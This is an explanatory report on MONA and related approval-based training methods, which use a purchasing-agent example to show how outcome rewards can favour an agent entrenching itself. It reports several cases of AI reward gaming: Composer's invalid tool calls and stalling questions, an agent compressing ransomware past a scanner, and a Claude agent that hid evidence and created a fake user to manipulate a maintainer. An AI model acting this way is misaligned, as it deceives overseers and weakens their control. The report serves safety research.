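# Rewarding AI agents by foresighted approval instead of outcomes: MONA, decoupled approval and process-based supervision

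## How outcome rewards can reinforce influence in a deployed agent

Reinforcement learning trains an AI system by trial and error. The system acts, the action gets a score, and an algorithm adjusts the system so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. Often the score depends on results, such as whether the program ran, the customer clicked or the user came back. A few proposals in AI safety would instead have an overseer (a person, a model, or people assisted by models) score each action by whether it looks like a good idea, without seeing how things turned out. One of these is MONA, short for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, which a team at Google DeepMind published in January 2025. Decoupled approval and process-based supervision are older proposals of the same kind.

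The case for these proposals is clearest for an agent that a company already uses. The agent's influence depends on who relies on it, what it can access, and whether anyone checks its output. Some of its actions can increase that influence, which can lead to higher scores later. Training on outcomes then rewards those actions, whether or not anyone wanted the agent to take them.

### How later reward reaches an earlier action

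The *agent* is the system that acts, and the *environment* is everything it acts on. The agent's *policy* is the rule that picks an action from what the agent has observed so far; for a language model, the policy is the model itself. A *step* is a unit of behaviour that ends when a reward arrives or when the environment responds in a way the agent could take into account. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) gives a single turn of dialogue and a single HTTP call (one request to a web server) as natural steps. An *episode* is the whole run of steps from the start of a task to its end. The *reward* is the number that a step receives.

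Training usually maximizes the *return*, which is the reward now plus all the reward still to come. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, defines it in the standard way:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + γ³r₄ + …

Here γ, the *discount factor*, lies between 0 and 1 and gives later rewards less weight. At γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 that arrives after fifteen steps counts for 0.86. A discount factor below 1 keeps the sum finite in a task that never ends, and it favours reaching a goal sooner. At γ = 0, only the reward at the present step counts, and such an agent is usually called *myopic*. Below, "ordinary RL" means reinforcement learning that maximizes the return over a whole episode.

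Suppose a company has a purchasing agent whose score rises with the number of orders it completes. On the first step, the agent can do routine work (A), make itself the only route for unusual orders that need special approval (B), or clean up the supplier database (C). On the next three steps, it collects the rewards made available by that choice. C raises later rewards because clean records mean fewer failed orders. B also raises them, because every unusual order now has to go through the agent, but it doesn't improve the company's purchasing and it removes the other routes staff had for those orders.

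| Choice on the first step | Reward now | Reward on each of three later steps | Return at discount 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: routine work | 1 | 1 | 3.44 |
| B: become the only route for exceptions | 0 | 2 | 4.88 |
| C: clean the supplier database | 0 | 1.5 | 3.66 |

The return at any step equals that step's reward plus 0.9 times the return at the next step, so we can calculate returns backwards from the last step. For B, the return at the last step is 2. The return at the step before it is 2 + 0.9 × 2 = 3.8, and at the one before that it is 2 + 0.9 × 3.8 = 5.42. The opening move has no reward of its own, so its return is 0 + 0.9 × 5.42 = 4.88, all of which comes from later rewards.

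Policy gradient methods, a common family of algorithms, turn such numbers into behaviour. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain explain in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* that the algorithm lets the policy behave randomly, observes which actions lead to high or low reward, and makes the high-reward actions more likely and the low-reward ones less likely. Many versions measure high and low against an average. If the purchasing agent starts by choosing A, B and C equally often, its average return is 3.99. B's return is 0.89 above that, so B becomes more common. A's is 0.55 below and C's is 0.33 below, so both become rarer, even though C was the only investment the company would have been glad of. This can happen without the agent planning to gain control, as long as it sometimes chooses B by chance during training.

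B and C both sacrifice reward now for more later, and nothing else in the arithmetic distinguishes them. Lowering the discount factor doesn't help much either. With these numbers, B beats C at every discount factor above zero. B also beats A at discount factors above roughly 0.54, while C does so only above roughly 0.81. A moderately more short-sighted agent would therefore give up cleaning the database well before it gave up taking over the exceptions.

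### Reward hacking in one step and in several

Reward hacking happens when an agent gets a high reward in a way that its designers would not want if they understood it. Farquhar and colleagues distinguish two kinds. In *single-step reward hacking*, one undesired action receives a high reward by itself. Their example is a chatbot that agrees with a user's mistaken belief because people rate agreement highly. In *multi-step reward hacking*, the agent gets a high return by following an undesired strategy over several steps, at least two of which are jointly necessary for that return but individually insufficient.

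B fits the multi-step definition if the company would object to it. Taking over the exceptions earns no immediate reward, but it lets the agent earn 2 a step later by handling them. Such a hack can be hard to catch because each step can look harmless on its own. A reviewer would see a tidy proposal to centralize some paperwork at the first step and an agent clearing exceptions at a good pace at the third. Farquhar and colleagues add that an early step can undermine the evaluation of later ones, and that long sequences can lead to situations no human has seen before, where nobody knows how far to trust the reward.

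The usual remedy, called patching, is to change the reward so that it no longer favours the bad behaviour, but this depends on someone noticing the behaviour. *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning* (Baum, 2026) analyses agents that earn reward for accomplishing a mission and lose reward when an imperfect monitor catches them breaking a safety rule. Whenever breaking the rule still yields more expected reward after penalties, reward optimization can favour treating the rule as an obstacle to get around.

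In the purchasing agent example, B earns 1.22 more than C. If a monitor detects B one time in ten, the fine must exceed 12.2, two and a half times B's total reward, for C to have the higher expected reward. If the monitor detects B one time in a hundred, the fine must exceed 122. The detection rate may also fall, since Baum argues that more training can make the agent better at evading the monitor.

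Farquhar and colleagues describe a hypothetical case of the same thing. A company trains an agent to make a profit using a computer, and the agent learns to send ransomware by email. A basic scanner of outgoing code catches it. If the company then trains the agent against the scanner with ordinary RL, the agent may learn to compress the malicious code so that the scanner misses it. Both arguments concern what the incentives favour. How often real training runs lead to such behaviour is an empirical question that neither argument settles.

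### Agents that learn from live use

Training on signals from a product's own users is already commercial practice. In September 2025, Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, described how it trains Tab, a model that suggests the next edit as a programmer types and handles over 400 million requests a day. The training signal is whether the user accepts or rejects the suggestion. In the simplified reward that Jackson and colleagues give, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one loses 0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, showing a suggestion has an expected reward of 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p), which is positive only when p is above 25%. Cursor took 1.5 to 2 hours to release a version and collect the data for the next update. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, with a 28% higher acceptance rate.

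Cursor extended the approach to its coding agent, Composer, in March 2026. Composer reads files, runs commands and edits code, so it resembles the purchasing agent much more than an autocomplete model does. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* how Cursor converts users' responses into reward and can release an improved version as often as every five hours. In live comparison tests, the measure of edits that persisted in the user's code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and response delay fell by 10.3%.

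Composer also learned two ways to avoid negative rewards. The training system originally discarded examples with an invalid tool call, such as a malformed request to read a file, so Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail. Later it learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. Cursor's staff noticed the second behavior through monitoring and changed the reward.

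*Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025) describes one of two cases Meta has reported. The researchers took pairs of past Facebook ads that differed only in their text and trained a reward model to predict which text had the higher click-through rate (the share of views that end in a click). They then trained a model to write ads that the reward model scored highly. In a ten-week randomized test in 2024 with nearly 35,000 US advertisers, the click-through rate was 6.7% higher than with a model that imitated curated ads. Clicks were a proxy for purchases, the true goal, which are too rare to give a clean signal.

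*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes training the Meta AI chatbot using the heart-shaped "Love" reaction that users can attach to a reply. Only about 0.1% of messages get one. The researchers trained a model to predict the reaction and combined its score with separate scores for helpfulness and safety. Giving the Love score a modest weight raised Love reactions by 9.7% in a live test. Tripling that weight raised them by 28% but reduced measured helpfulness more. When the training was pushed too far, the chatbot began ending its messages with lines like "Bye! Sending Love!"

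None of these accounts documents an agent that gained influence on one step and turned it into reward on a later one. The reported loopholes look like single-step hacks: a broken tool call, a needless question, an affectionate sign-off. Jackson and colleagues also reasonably argue that live training helps expose hacks. In a simulation, a model that cheats simply gets a higher score, whereas real users with work to do are less forgiving, so each attempted hack becomes something like a bug report. This works for behaviour that annoys users, but an agent that has become the only way to get an exception may not annoy anyone for quite a while.

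The signals are also likely to cover longer periods. Jackson and colleagues expect agents to work for hours between contacts with the user, who will then judge a complete outcome instead of a single edit. Han and colleagues chose the heart partly because it correlated with retention, measured by whether new users were still active in their second week. They list next-day return to the chatbot among the signals a company could train on, though they warn that very long-term signals such as retention are much harder to model. Training on return visits would reinforce whatever brings people back, including dependence.

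At the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026, Paul Christiano and Geoffrey Hinton warned that training gives AI systems an incentive to get a high score, which is different from teaching them to help, and that the systems are learning to game the grading (Field, 2026, *'Sock puppets'*). Christiano, who helped invent training from human feedback and recently joined OpenAI's board, told the audience to expect "a high risk of an AI takeover" over the next three years. The lecture's example was a Claude agent in a safety evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute. The agent posted malicious code to GitHub to complete its task, hid the evidence, and created a fake user to persuade the human maintainer. It used manipulation over several steps to get a result, though we can't tell from this incident alone which part of its training produced the behavior.

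In *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), an interview from the same month, Christiano predicts that fixing reward hacks and building better graders will help for the next few generations of models, but he does not regard better grading as a lasting answer. He also thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of keeping superintelligence under control.

### Two separate choices

Training on outcomes combines two independent design decisions that people tend to treat as one. The first is whether the overseer or scoring system has access to an action's consequences when scoring it. The second is whether the training algorithm passes later reward back to earlier actions.

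| | Judge sees the consequences | Judge does not see the consequences |
|---|---|---|
| **Later reward flows back to earlier actions** | Ordinary RL on outcomes | Step rewards with full-horizon RL |
| **Each reward stays with its own action** | Single actions scored by their results, such as ad text trained on clicks | Per-response human feedback; MONA |

Most people have encountered reinforcement learning in chatbots through human feedback on individual responses, usually called RLHF. An annotator compares or rates replies, a reward model learns to predict those judgments, and the chatbot trains against the reward model. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explains that an episode normally consists of one prompt and one reply, and the reply does not determine the next prompt. Implementations generally set the discount factor to 1 because the many small pieces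 of text in a reply share one reward, so the whole reply counts as a single action. This does not make the training far-sighted when the episode ends with that reply. Lambert notes that developers can also model a conversation of several turns as one longer episode, which allows reward to flow back from a later turn to an earlier one.

MONA is in the same cell but is meant for agents whose actions affect what happens next. Its overseer scores each action partly by predicting how useful it will be later, and training reinforces the action using only that score.

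The purchasing agent shows why changing only one of the two decisions may not be enough. Suppose the overseer never looks at results and marks each step on the quality of the work, while ordinary RL still adds up the marks. After B, the agent has more exceptions to do good work on. If it then earns 2 marks a step instead of 1, RL credits B with those later marks, exactly as before. Process-based supervision, which rewards the steps of the work instead of its result, is vulnerable to this whenever its developers train over the full episode.

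If later rewards no longer flow back to earlier steps, but the overseer waits three steps and grades the opening move on its results, the overseer sees results worth 4.88 from B and awards B the full amount directly. B wins again, even though the training algorithm looks at only one step's reward. B's score depends on what the overseer thinks of B only when the overseer judges it in advance and later rewards do not flow back. An overseer who dislikes the idea of one agent controlling every exception can then give B a low score, and the later rewards of 2 will not outweigh it.

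In their main experiments, Farquhar and colleagues gave the MONA agent and the ordinary RL agent the same rewards and varied only whether later rewards reinforced earlier actions.

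## Training each action only on its own reward

Myopic optimization is the half of MONA that stops later rewards from reinforcing earlier actions. In ordinary RL, training favours the action *a* that maximizes

r(s, a) + γ × (expected return from the next state onward)

Here *s* is the state, or the situation the agent acts in, and r(s, a) is the reward for taking action *a* there. Myopic optimization drops the second term, which is the same as setting the discount factor to 0, so it favours the action with the highest r(s, a).

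In the purchasing example, a myopic agent chooses routine work (A) rather than taking over the exceptions (B) or cleaning the supplier database (C), because only A earns a reward (1) on the first step. If the agent starts by choosing all three equally often, its average reward is 0.33. A's reward is 0.67 above that average, and the rewards for B and C are each 0.33 below it. Training makes B rarer, which the company would welcome, but it makes C rarer at exactly the same rate. This is because B and C differ only in their later effects, which the myopic objective leaves out.

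### Two ways to cut off later rewards

Farquhar and colleagues implemented the cut in two ways. For language models, they used a policy gradient method. The agent works through whole episodes as usual, and the training system records each one. Before the update, the system splits every record into one-step episodes, each with one state, one action and one reward. If the reward doesn't already include the overseer's approval, the system adds it. A standard policy gradient update then runs on the one-step episodes. The update algorithm needs no changes because the return of a one-step episode is just its reward.

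Suppose the purchasing agent opens with B and then clears exceptions for three steps. Ordinary RL treats this as one episode with rewards 0, 2, 2 and 2, and credits the opening move with 4.88. After the split, each step is its own episode, with its own reward as the return. The opening move gets 0 and becomes rarer. The other three moves each get 2, so the agent still learns to handle exceptions well. The split changes only how actions are credited, so each step still begins in the situation the previous step left behind.

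For a language model, a single step can be quite long. In one experiment, the agent writes tests for a program in its first step and the program itself in its second, with up to 4,096 tokens (word fragments) per step. Training separates rewards only between these two steps, so it can still reinforce a scheme that the agent carries out within a single reply.

Heath (2026) independently rebuilt part of this work in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*. Heath's code runs four copies of the environment in parallel, repacks their records into short episodes, and includes a test that every reward stays attached to its own step. A slip of one position would credit each action with the next action's reward, which the method is designed to prevent.

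The other implementation uses *value iteration*, which suits environments small enough for a computer to list every state. Farquhar and colleagues used it in a gridworld, a simple simulated world of squares. The algorithm starts by giving every state a value of 0. It then repeats this update for every state:

new value of s = the maximum over actions of [r(s, a) + expected old value of the next state]

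Each update lets the algorithm look one step further ahead. After one update, a state's value is the best single reward available there, and after two it is the best expected sum of two rewards. Farquhar and colleagues stopped after M updates and had the agent act on the final values. Setting M to 1 gives the myopic agent, and setting it to the maximum length of an episode, T (50 steps in the gridworld), gives ordinary RL. Value iteration also finds the best policy exactly, so differences between horizons come from the objective, not from luck during training.

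### Horizons longer than one step

The number M is the *optimization horizon*, and it allows settings between the two extremes. An *M-step* objective adds up the rewards for the present step and the M − 1 steps after it:

r₁ + γr₂ + … + γ^(M−1) r_M

The MONA paper counts M inconsistently. Its formula for this variant adds up M + 1 rewards, while its experiments label the fully myopic agent M = 1. This report uses the convention in Heath's formula, which has as many terms as the horizon, so M = 1 is myopic optimization and M = T is ordinary RL. The MONA paper's formula also adds the overseer's approval once, at the end of the window, whereas its gridworld implementation adds approval to the reward on every step.

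Without any approval, the purchasing agent's choices at a discount factor of 0.9 score as follows:

| Horizon M | A: routine work | B: take over exceptions | C: clean the database | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | A |
| 2 | 1.90 | 1.80 | 1.35 | A |
| 3 | 2.71 | 3.42 | 2.57 | B |
| 4 | 3.44 | 4.88 | 3.66 | B |

No horizon makes the agent choose C, the useful investment. B overtakes A at a horizon of three steps, and when C also overtakes A, at four, B is well ahead of both. A horizon shorter than three steps rules out B, but the agent then chooses A.

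One advantage of a fixed M-step horizon over a low discount factor is that it can give nearby rewards their full weight while excluding all rewards beyond the horizon. Discounting shrinks later rewards but never removes them. At γ = 0.5, a reward ten steps away counts for about a thousandth of its size, so a payoff of 1,000 still adds almost 1 to the score of the action that set it up.

It would be convenient if the horizon worked like a dial, with each extra step bringing more reward and more risk of hacking. Farquhar and colleagues treat this as a good rule of thumb, but they give a small counterexample. An agent makes one choice, up or down, and then follows a fixed path with three rewards:

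| Path | Rewards | Score at M = 1 | Score at M = 2 | Score at M = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up | 1, −10, 100 | 1 | −9 | 91 |
| Down | −1, 10, −100 | −1 | 9 | −91 |

With a horizon of one step, the agent goes up because the first reward there is 1 rather than −1, and it ends with a total of 91. With a horizon of two, it also counts the second reward, which is −10 on the upper path and 10 on the lower one, so it goes down and ends with −91. With a horizon of three, it goes up again. Optimizing over the full episode always gives the highest total reward, but lengthening a shorter horizon can lower the total. The myopic agent did well here only because the better first reward happened to be on the better path.

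The same kind of luck can lead an agent into a hack longer than its horizon. Suppose the purchasing agent has a horizon of two steps and the same discount factor of 0.9. During a busy week it can offer to handle the exceptions temporarily, which earns a reward of 2 immediately. From then on it can do ordinary work for a reward of 1 per step, or it can spend a step closing the staff's other routes, which earns 0 on that step and 3 on the next. The full hack takes three steps, one more than the agent's horizon.

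At the second step, closing the routes scores 0 + 0.9 × 3 = 2.7, against 1.9 for two steps of ordinary work, so the agent closes them. At the first step, offering to help scores 2 + 0.9 × 0 = 2, against 1.9, so the agent offers. The final reward of 3 lies outside the first step's window, but the agent still carries out the whole sequence because offering to help happens to score higher than ordinary work without that reward. An agent with a horizon of one would also offer to help, since 2 beats 1, but it would then choose ordinary work over closing the routes.

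This example also shows why horizons above one are harder to analyse. The reward of 3 is not counted in the first action's score, but it determines what the agent does at the second step. That reduces the second step's reward from 1 to 0, which lowers the score for offering to help from 2.9 to 2. Rewards outside the window can therefore affect an earlier action by changing behaviour inside the window. Farquhar and colleagues expect this effect to be more benign than direct optimization of the later reward, though they consider it hard to predict.

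They also argue that stumbling on a hack is much less dangerous than searching for one, and that myopic agents are highly unlikely to stumble on long hacks in the real world. This is a judgement they don't prove. It is convincing for hacks whose early steps earn nothing, like B, but less so for influence that grows out of good service, because the early steps there score well.

### Control incentives

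The formal argument for myopic optimization uses *causal influence diagrams*. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) defines such a diagram as a set of nodes joined by arrows that never form a loop. One kind of node stands for the agent's decision, another for its utility (the quantity it maximizes), and the rest for other features of the world. An arrow from one node to another means that the first can directly influence the second, and an arrow into a decision shows what the agent knows when it decides.

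Their example is a system that recommends posts and maximizes clicks. The choice of posts affects the user's opinions, and both the posts and the opinions affect clicks. The diagram contains the path

posts → opinions → clicks

so the system could raise its click rate by changing what the user thinks, for instance by showing posts that stir up strong emotions and make the user more predictable.

Everitt and colleagues call this an *instrumental control incentive*. An agent has this incentive over a variable if, under every optimal policy, it could change its expected utility by choosing its decision's effect on that variable independently of the decision's other effects. They prove that a diagram with a single decision allows such an incentive if and only if it contains a directed path from the decision, through the variable, to utility. Without such a path, either the decision can't affect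 the variable or the variable can't affect utility, so the agent gains nothing by controlling it. Under the definition of intention in *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024), an agent can intentionally cause an outcome only if the outcome lies on such a path.

Under this criterion, a missing path means there is no incentive, whatever the numbers are. If the path is present, some numbers would create an incentive, but those in a particular environment may not.

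Farquhar and colleagues apply the criterion to MONA in their Theorem 3.1. Let aᵢ be the agent's action at step i, sᵢ the resulting state, and rᵢ the reward for that step. In MONA, rᵢ has two parts, an immediate reward and the overseer's approval. They state that an ordinary RL agent choosing aᵢ has a control incentive over every state and reward from step i to the end of the episode. A MONA agent has a control incentive over sᵢ and both parts of rᵢ, but not over any later state or reward.

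The proof takes one action at a time and treats the agent's later actions as already settled by its policy. In ordinary RL, every reward from step i onward is part of the utility of aᵢ. For any later step j, the diagram contains the path

aᵢ → sᵢ → sᵢ₊₁ → … → sⱼ → rⱼ

Every state and reward on this path meets the criterion. For the MONA agent, only the two parts of the reward at step i count as utility, which leaves two short paths:

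aᵢ → sᵢ → immediate reward at step i

aᵢ → sᵢ → approval at step i

The action aᵢ still influences later states and rewards. But no arrow leads from them to the reward at step i, so no path runs from aᵢ through a later state to the agent's utility.

The proof is short because its main assumption, that nothing after sᵢ affects the approval at step i, is already built into the diagram. If the overseer waits to see the results before giving approval, the diagram gains an arrow from later states to approval, and the control incentive over those states returns. Everitt and colleagues propose a similar fix for the content recommender: rewarding it for the clicks predicted by a separate model of the user's original preferences, which removes the path through changed opinions. Farquhar and colleagues regard this as a special case of MONA with no reward from the environment.

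### What remains after the incentive is gone

Theorem 3.1 concerns the objective, so it doesn't establish how a trained agent will behave. In particular, it doesn't rule out side effects. Everitt and colleagues point out that every optimal policy may change a variable in the same way even when there is no incentive to control it. Suppose B earned 1.2 on the first step because it cleared a backlog. A myopic agent would then choose B over A, and the company would end up just as dependent on it as before. Heath makes the same point about MONA, noting that a short-horizon agent that receives the environment's reward can still stumble into a hack that earns reward immediately.

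The theorem also doesn't rule out every incentive. Since the action affects approval, the agent still gains from making the overseer think well of the action, whether or not the action deserves it. The criterion shows only whether an incentive is possible. Everitt and colleagues note that it can't compare the strengths of incentives, so it can't show whether the remaining pressure to mislead the overseer is slight or severe.

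Finally, a trained network may not be the optimal policy that the theorem describes. It may have picked up longer-term aims elsewhere, much as a language model trained only to predict the next token can write a coherent paragraph. Farquhar and colleagues therefore say that MONA removes the incentive RL creates for multi-step hacking, but doesn't guarantee that the agent won't do it.

### Blocking one path instead of the whole future

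A different method would remove B's advantage but not C's. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, call parts of the world *delicate* if they are hard to write a reward for and easy to harm through deliberate manipulation. A person's political beliefs are one example. Their method trains the agent on its action's effect on the whole return, excluding any effect that passes through the delicate part. To calculate this, the designers work out the return as though the delicate part had developed as it would have under some default action.

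They illustrate this with an agent that wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way round earns 1. The short way earns 10, but a person is blocking it. The agent can push the person into a river, which earns nothing by itself but opens the short way. An ordinary RL agent pushes the person in and earns 10. Under the path-specific objective, the designers calculate rewards as though the person were still blocking the short way. The short way then appears to earn nothing, so the agent goes the long way round. If the person falls into the river for some other reason, the agent takes the short way, because it still responds to the actual state of the world.

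For the purchasing agent, the delicate part would be the staff's other routes for getting exceptions approved. Suppose that with those routes open, the agent would earn only the ordinary reward of 1 per step after choosing B. B's return at a discount factor of 0.9 then falls from 4.88 to 2.44. A stays at 3.44 and C at 3.66, so the agent chooses C and cleans the database, a result that myopic optimization can't produce at any horizon.

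The difficulty is knowing what would have happened otherwise. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt suggest three ways to estimate it:

- simulate a default policy that the designers trust;
- use a rule for how the delicate part normally changes;
- hold the delicate part fixed at its starting value.

They consider the simulation the most principled option, but it requires a good model of the whole system. Experiments alone can't identify the quantity the method needs, except for effects within a single time step, so designers need a simulator or further assumptions. The framework covers several earlier proposals, including decoupled approval, where the delicate part is the mechanism that produces the reward.

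Removing the incentive also helps only if the delicate part is *stable*, meaning that unintended side effects are unlikely to damage it. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt tested this in a simulated recommender with ten types of user and ten types of article, treating users' preferences as delicate. All three estimates slowed the drift in preferences without meaningfully reducing recommendation accuracy, but none stopped it. Simulated users grow more interested in whatever they see, so even random recommendations changed their preferences somewhat.

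Path-specific training also requires designers to name in advance what the agent must not use as a means. For example, a company that had never thought about its staff's other routes would not have protected them. Myopic optimization needs no list. It ignores the later rewards from every kind of influence, including kinds nobody anticipated, but it also ignores the later rewards from cleaning the database.

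## Putting the overseer's forecast into the reward

With myopic optimization alone, the purchasing agent never learns to clean the supplier database (C), because all of C's benefits come later. The other half of MONA addresses this by having an overseer estimate, when the agent acts, how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. The agent receives this estimate immediately as part of its reward. Farquhar and colleagues call the estimate *non-myopic approval*.

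### Approval-directed agents and TAMER

In 2014 Paul Christiano proposed building *approval-directed agents*. Such an agent estimates how highly a human overseer would rate each action after thinking about it at length, then takes the action with the highest expected rating. An approval-directed chess program plays the move its overseer thinks is good rather than whatever move wins, so it misses brilliant moves that the overseer can't appreciate. Christiano expected mistakes to be milder than with goal-directed agents. If the overseer rates carelessly, the agent acts carelessly, but an agent given a slightly wrong goal may work against its users and hide the fact.

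The overseer also has to rate how good each action is, not just identify the best one. In Christiano's example, an agent thinks a bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing and believes its overseer knows whether it will. If the overseer gives the best action a 1 and everything else a 0, driving across has an expected rating of 0.99 and a detour has 0.01, so the agent drives across. If the overseer instead rates driving onto a collapsing bridge −1,000, the expected rating of driving across falls to about −9 and the agent takes the detour.

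Knox and Stone (2009) had already built a similar framework, TAMER, described in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, though their purpose was to let people who can't program train agents quickly. A person watches the agent and signals approval or disapproval, for instance by pressing a button. The agent learns to predict that signal for any action in any situation and picks the action with the highest prediction. It receives no reward from the environment and doesn't add up future signals. Knox and Stone reasoned that it doesn't need to, because an attentive trainer already considers an action's long-term effects when judging it. The agent therefore doesn't have to work out which of its many past actions led to a late reward.

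*Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017) describes this in reinforcement learning terms. Because a TAMER agent considers only the next signal, one can interpret each signal as an example of the action's optimal value, which is its immediate reward plus the best return achievable afterwards.

Three years after TAMER, Knox and Stone, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, tested what happens when an agent does add up the signals. They used mountain car, a standard problem in which a simulated car has to rock back and forth between two hills until it can reach the top of one. For the reward, they used models of the feedback that 19 people had given, testing each model at discount factors from 0 to 1. At a discount factor of 1, the car failed to reach the top within 400 steps with all 19 models. At 0.99, it failed with 18 of them.

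The likely cause is that people praise more than they scold. In earlier experiments, 45 of 46 trainers gave more positive reward than negative. An agent that adds up praise can do best by going in circles to collect it, since reaching the goal ends the episode. Knox and Stone watched agents trained on five of the models at a discount factor of 1, and all five went in circles. They caution that the 19 people had been training a short-sighted agent and may have adapted their feedback to it. Even so, the result illustrates how adding up judgments that already look ahead can count the same future benefits several times.

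### Adding approval to the immediate reward

MONA trains the agent to choose the action *a* that maximizes

rᴵ(s, a) + rᴬ(s, a)

Here rᴵ is the immediate reward for taking action *a* in situation *s*, and rᴬ is the overseer's approval of that action. Because the formula omits later rewards, any reward for foresight has to come from rᴬ.

Suppose the head of purchasing oversees the agent and compares each action's future benefit with that of routine work (A). Cleaning the database should raise the reward from 1 to 1.5 on each of the next three steps. With a discount factor of 0.9, the total gain is 0.5 × (0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729), or about 1.22. Taking over the exceptions (B) changes who handles unusual orders, but the head of purchasing can't see how it would improve the work, so B gets no approval.

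| Choice on the first step | Immediate reward | Approval | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: routine work | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| B: take over exceptions | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C: clean the database | 0 | 1.22 | 1.22 |

If the agent starts by choosing all three equally often, its average total is 0.74. C is 0.48 above that average, A is 0.26 above it, and B is 0.74 below it, so training at first makes A and C more common and B rarer. Once B is rare, the agent learns to choose C and clean the database, because C's total is 0.22 higher than A's. The full returns of C and A (3.66 and 3.44) differ by the same amount because the overseer's forecast was correct.

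The overseer could also report the total value of what follows instead of the improvement over routine work. This would add 2.44 to every option, so the ranking wouldn't change. Farquhar and colleagues did this in their gridworld, computing approval from the future reward expected under a policy that does the task as intended.

Approval would not have been enough without myopic optimization. If ordinary RL had added the same 1.22 to C's full return, C would only have tied B at 4.88.

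The effect of a mistaken forecast depends on whether it is too low or too high. If the head of purchasing expects a gain of only 0.9 from C, the agent does routine work and the company misses an improvement. If the head of purchasing instead forecasts C correctly but likes the sound of a single contact point for exceptions, and so credits B with a gain of 1.5, the totals are 1.5 for B, 1.22 for C and 1 for A. Only B is above the average of 1.24, so training reinforces B.

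In that case the agent takes over the exceptions even though no later reward has flowed back to its first move. B now earns a high reward by itself, so the hack has become a single-step one. Under ordinary RL the agent chose B regardless of what anyone thought of it, but here it chooses B only if the overseer mistakes B for a good idea.

### What the overseer has to judge

The overseer can be asked something as open as "how much will this help?", but the language-model experiments used much narrower questions. In the experiment where the agent writes tests before writing a program, the overseer is a fixed copy of Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash model, which sees the programming problem and the tests. It is instructed to work out the correct output for each test and compare it with the output the agent wrote. A test scores 1 if its input is valid and its expected output is correct, 0.3 if only one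 of those holds, and 0 otherwise. The average score is the main part of the reward for that step. The overseer is not instructed to judge whether the tests cover enough cases to be useful.

In another experiment, the agent summarizes a loan application and then uses only the summary to decide whether to grant the loan. The same Gemini model rates, from 0 to 10, how much the summary discusses or hints at the applicant's nationality, and the training system turns a rating of 10 into a penalty of 1.

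Neither set of instructions requires a forecast. The foresight came from the designers, who decided in advance that correct tests and summaries that omit nationality would serve the final goal. Farquhar and colleagues count these scores as approval because the scores relate to the final goal only indirectly. Such scores are enough to test the effect of cutting off later rewards, but they give much less evidence about whether an overseer can sensibly score an open-ended action such as cleaning a database.

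In these experiments, a single score served as both immediate reward and approval, and Farquhar and colleagues expect that many practical systems won't separate the two. When the environment supplies the immediate reward and a person supplies the approval, both need to be on the same scale. For example, if the head of purchasing could give at most 1 point of approval, C could at best tie with routine work.

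Designers could also produce the reward with a fixed rule, a model trained on people's ratings, or an AI system that checks each action against written principles. The agent could explain its action before the overseer judges it, though this makes it easier for the agent to persuade the overseer to approve a bad one. Since training can happen offline, a judgment could take far longer than would be practical in live use.

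The main restriction is that approval must not depend on observing what the action led to. This rules out several automatic methods that score each step of an attempt by working backwards from the final outcome.

### Six ways to construct approval

Many intermediate cases lie between an overseer's guess and an observed result. Farquhar and colleagues describe six constructions, in roughly decreasing order of safety. The purchasing agent illustrates how they differ. B doubles the reward from 1 to 2 on each of the three later steps, so its true gain over routine work is 2.44 in reward. C's total is 1.22 if its own forecast is accurate.

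| Where the approval comes from | Total for B | Does the agent learn B? |
|---|---|---|
| The overseer predicts how they would finish the task themselves | 0 | No |
| The overseer predicts the action's value if the agent carries on | 0 | Only if the overseer misjudges it |
| A stronger predictor forecasts the reward | 2.44 | Yes |
| The overseer finishes the task, in a simulator or for real | Up to 2.44 | Yes, if the overseer clears the exceptions |
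| The agent finishes the task in a simulator | Up to 2.44 | Yes, if the simulator includes the exceptions |
| The agent finishes the task for real | 2.44 | Yes |

The safest construction uses only the overseer's own plan. The overseer looks at the situation and the action, imagines completing the task personally, and approves the action to the extent that it would help. The first step of a hack therefore gets no credit if the overseer wouldn't carry out the hack. For example, the head of purchasing, imagining placing orders for a week, has no use for a rule that sends every exception to the agent. But the overseer must be able to complete the whole plan. If cleaning the database helps only because the agent can then check thousands of records an hour, an overseer who imagines checking them by hand will see little point in cleaning it.

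Farquhar and colleagues think this is probably too conservative, because judging a plan is usually easier than devising and executing one. In their second construction, the overseer assumes that the agent will carry on and estimates how useful the action will be, without seeing what the agent does next. They expect this to be the right choice in many cases and say they used it in their main experiments. It lets the overseer credit work that only the agent could do, but not benefits the overseer doesn't understand. Approval then depends partly on how the overseer assumes the agent will behave later. An overseer who expects the agent to handle exceptions promptly and fairly may approve B for that reason.

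The overseer can also give either of these questions to a more capable predictor, such as a prediction market or a research team. This allows more ambitious strategies, because the predictor may understand plans that the overseer doesn't. It can also allow B again, even though nobody has looked at an outcome.

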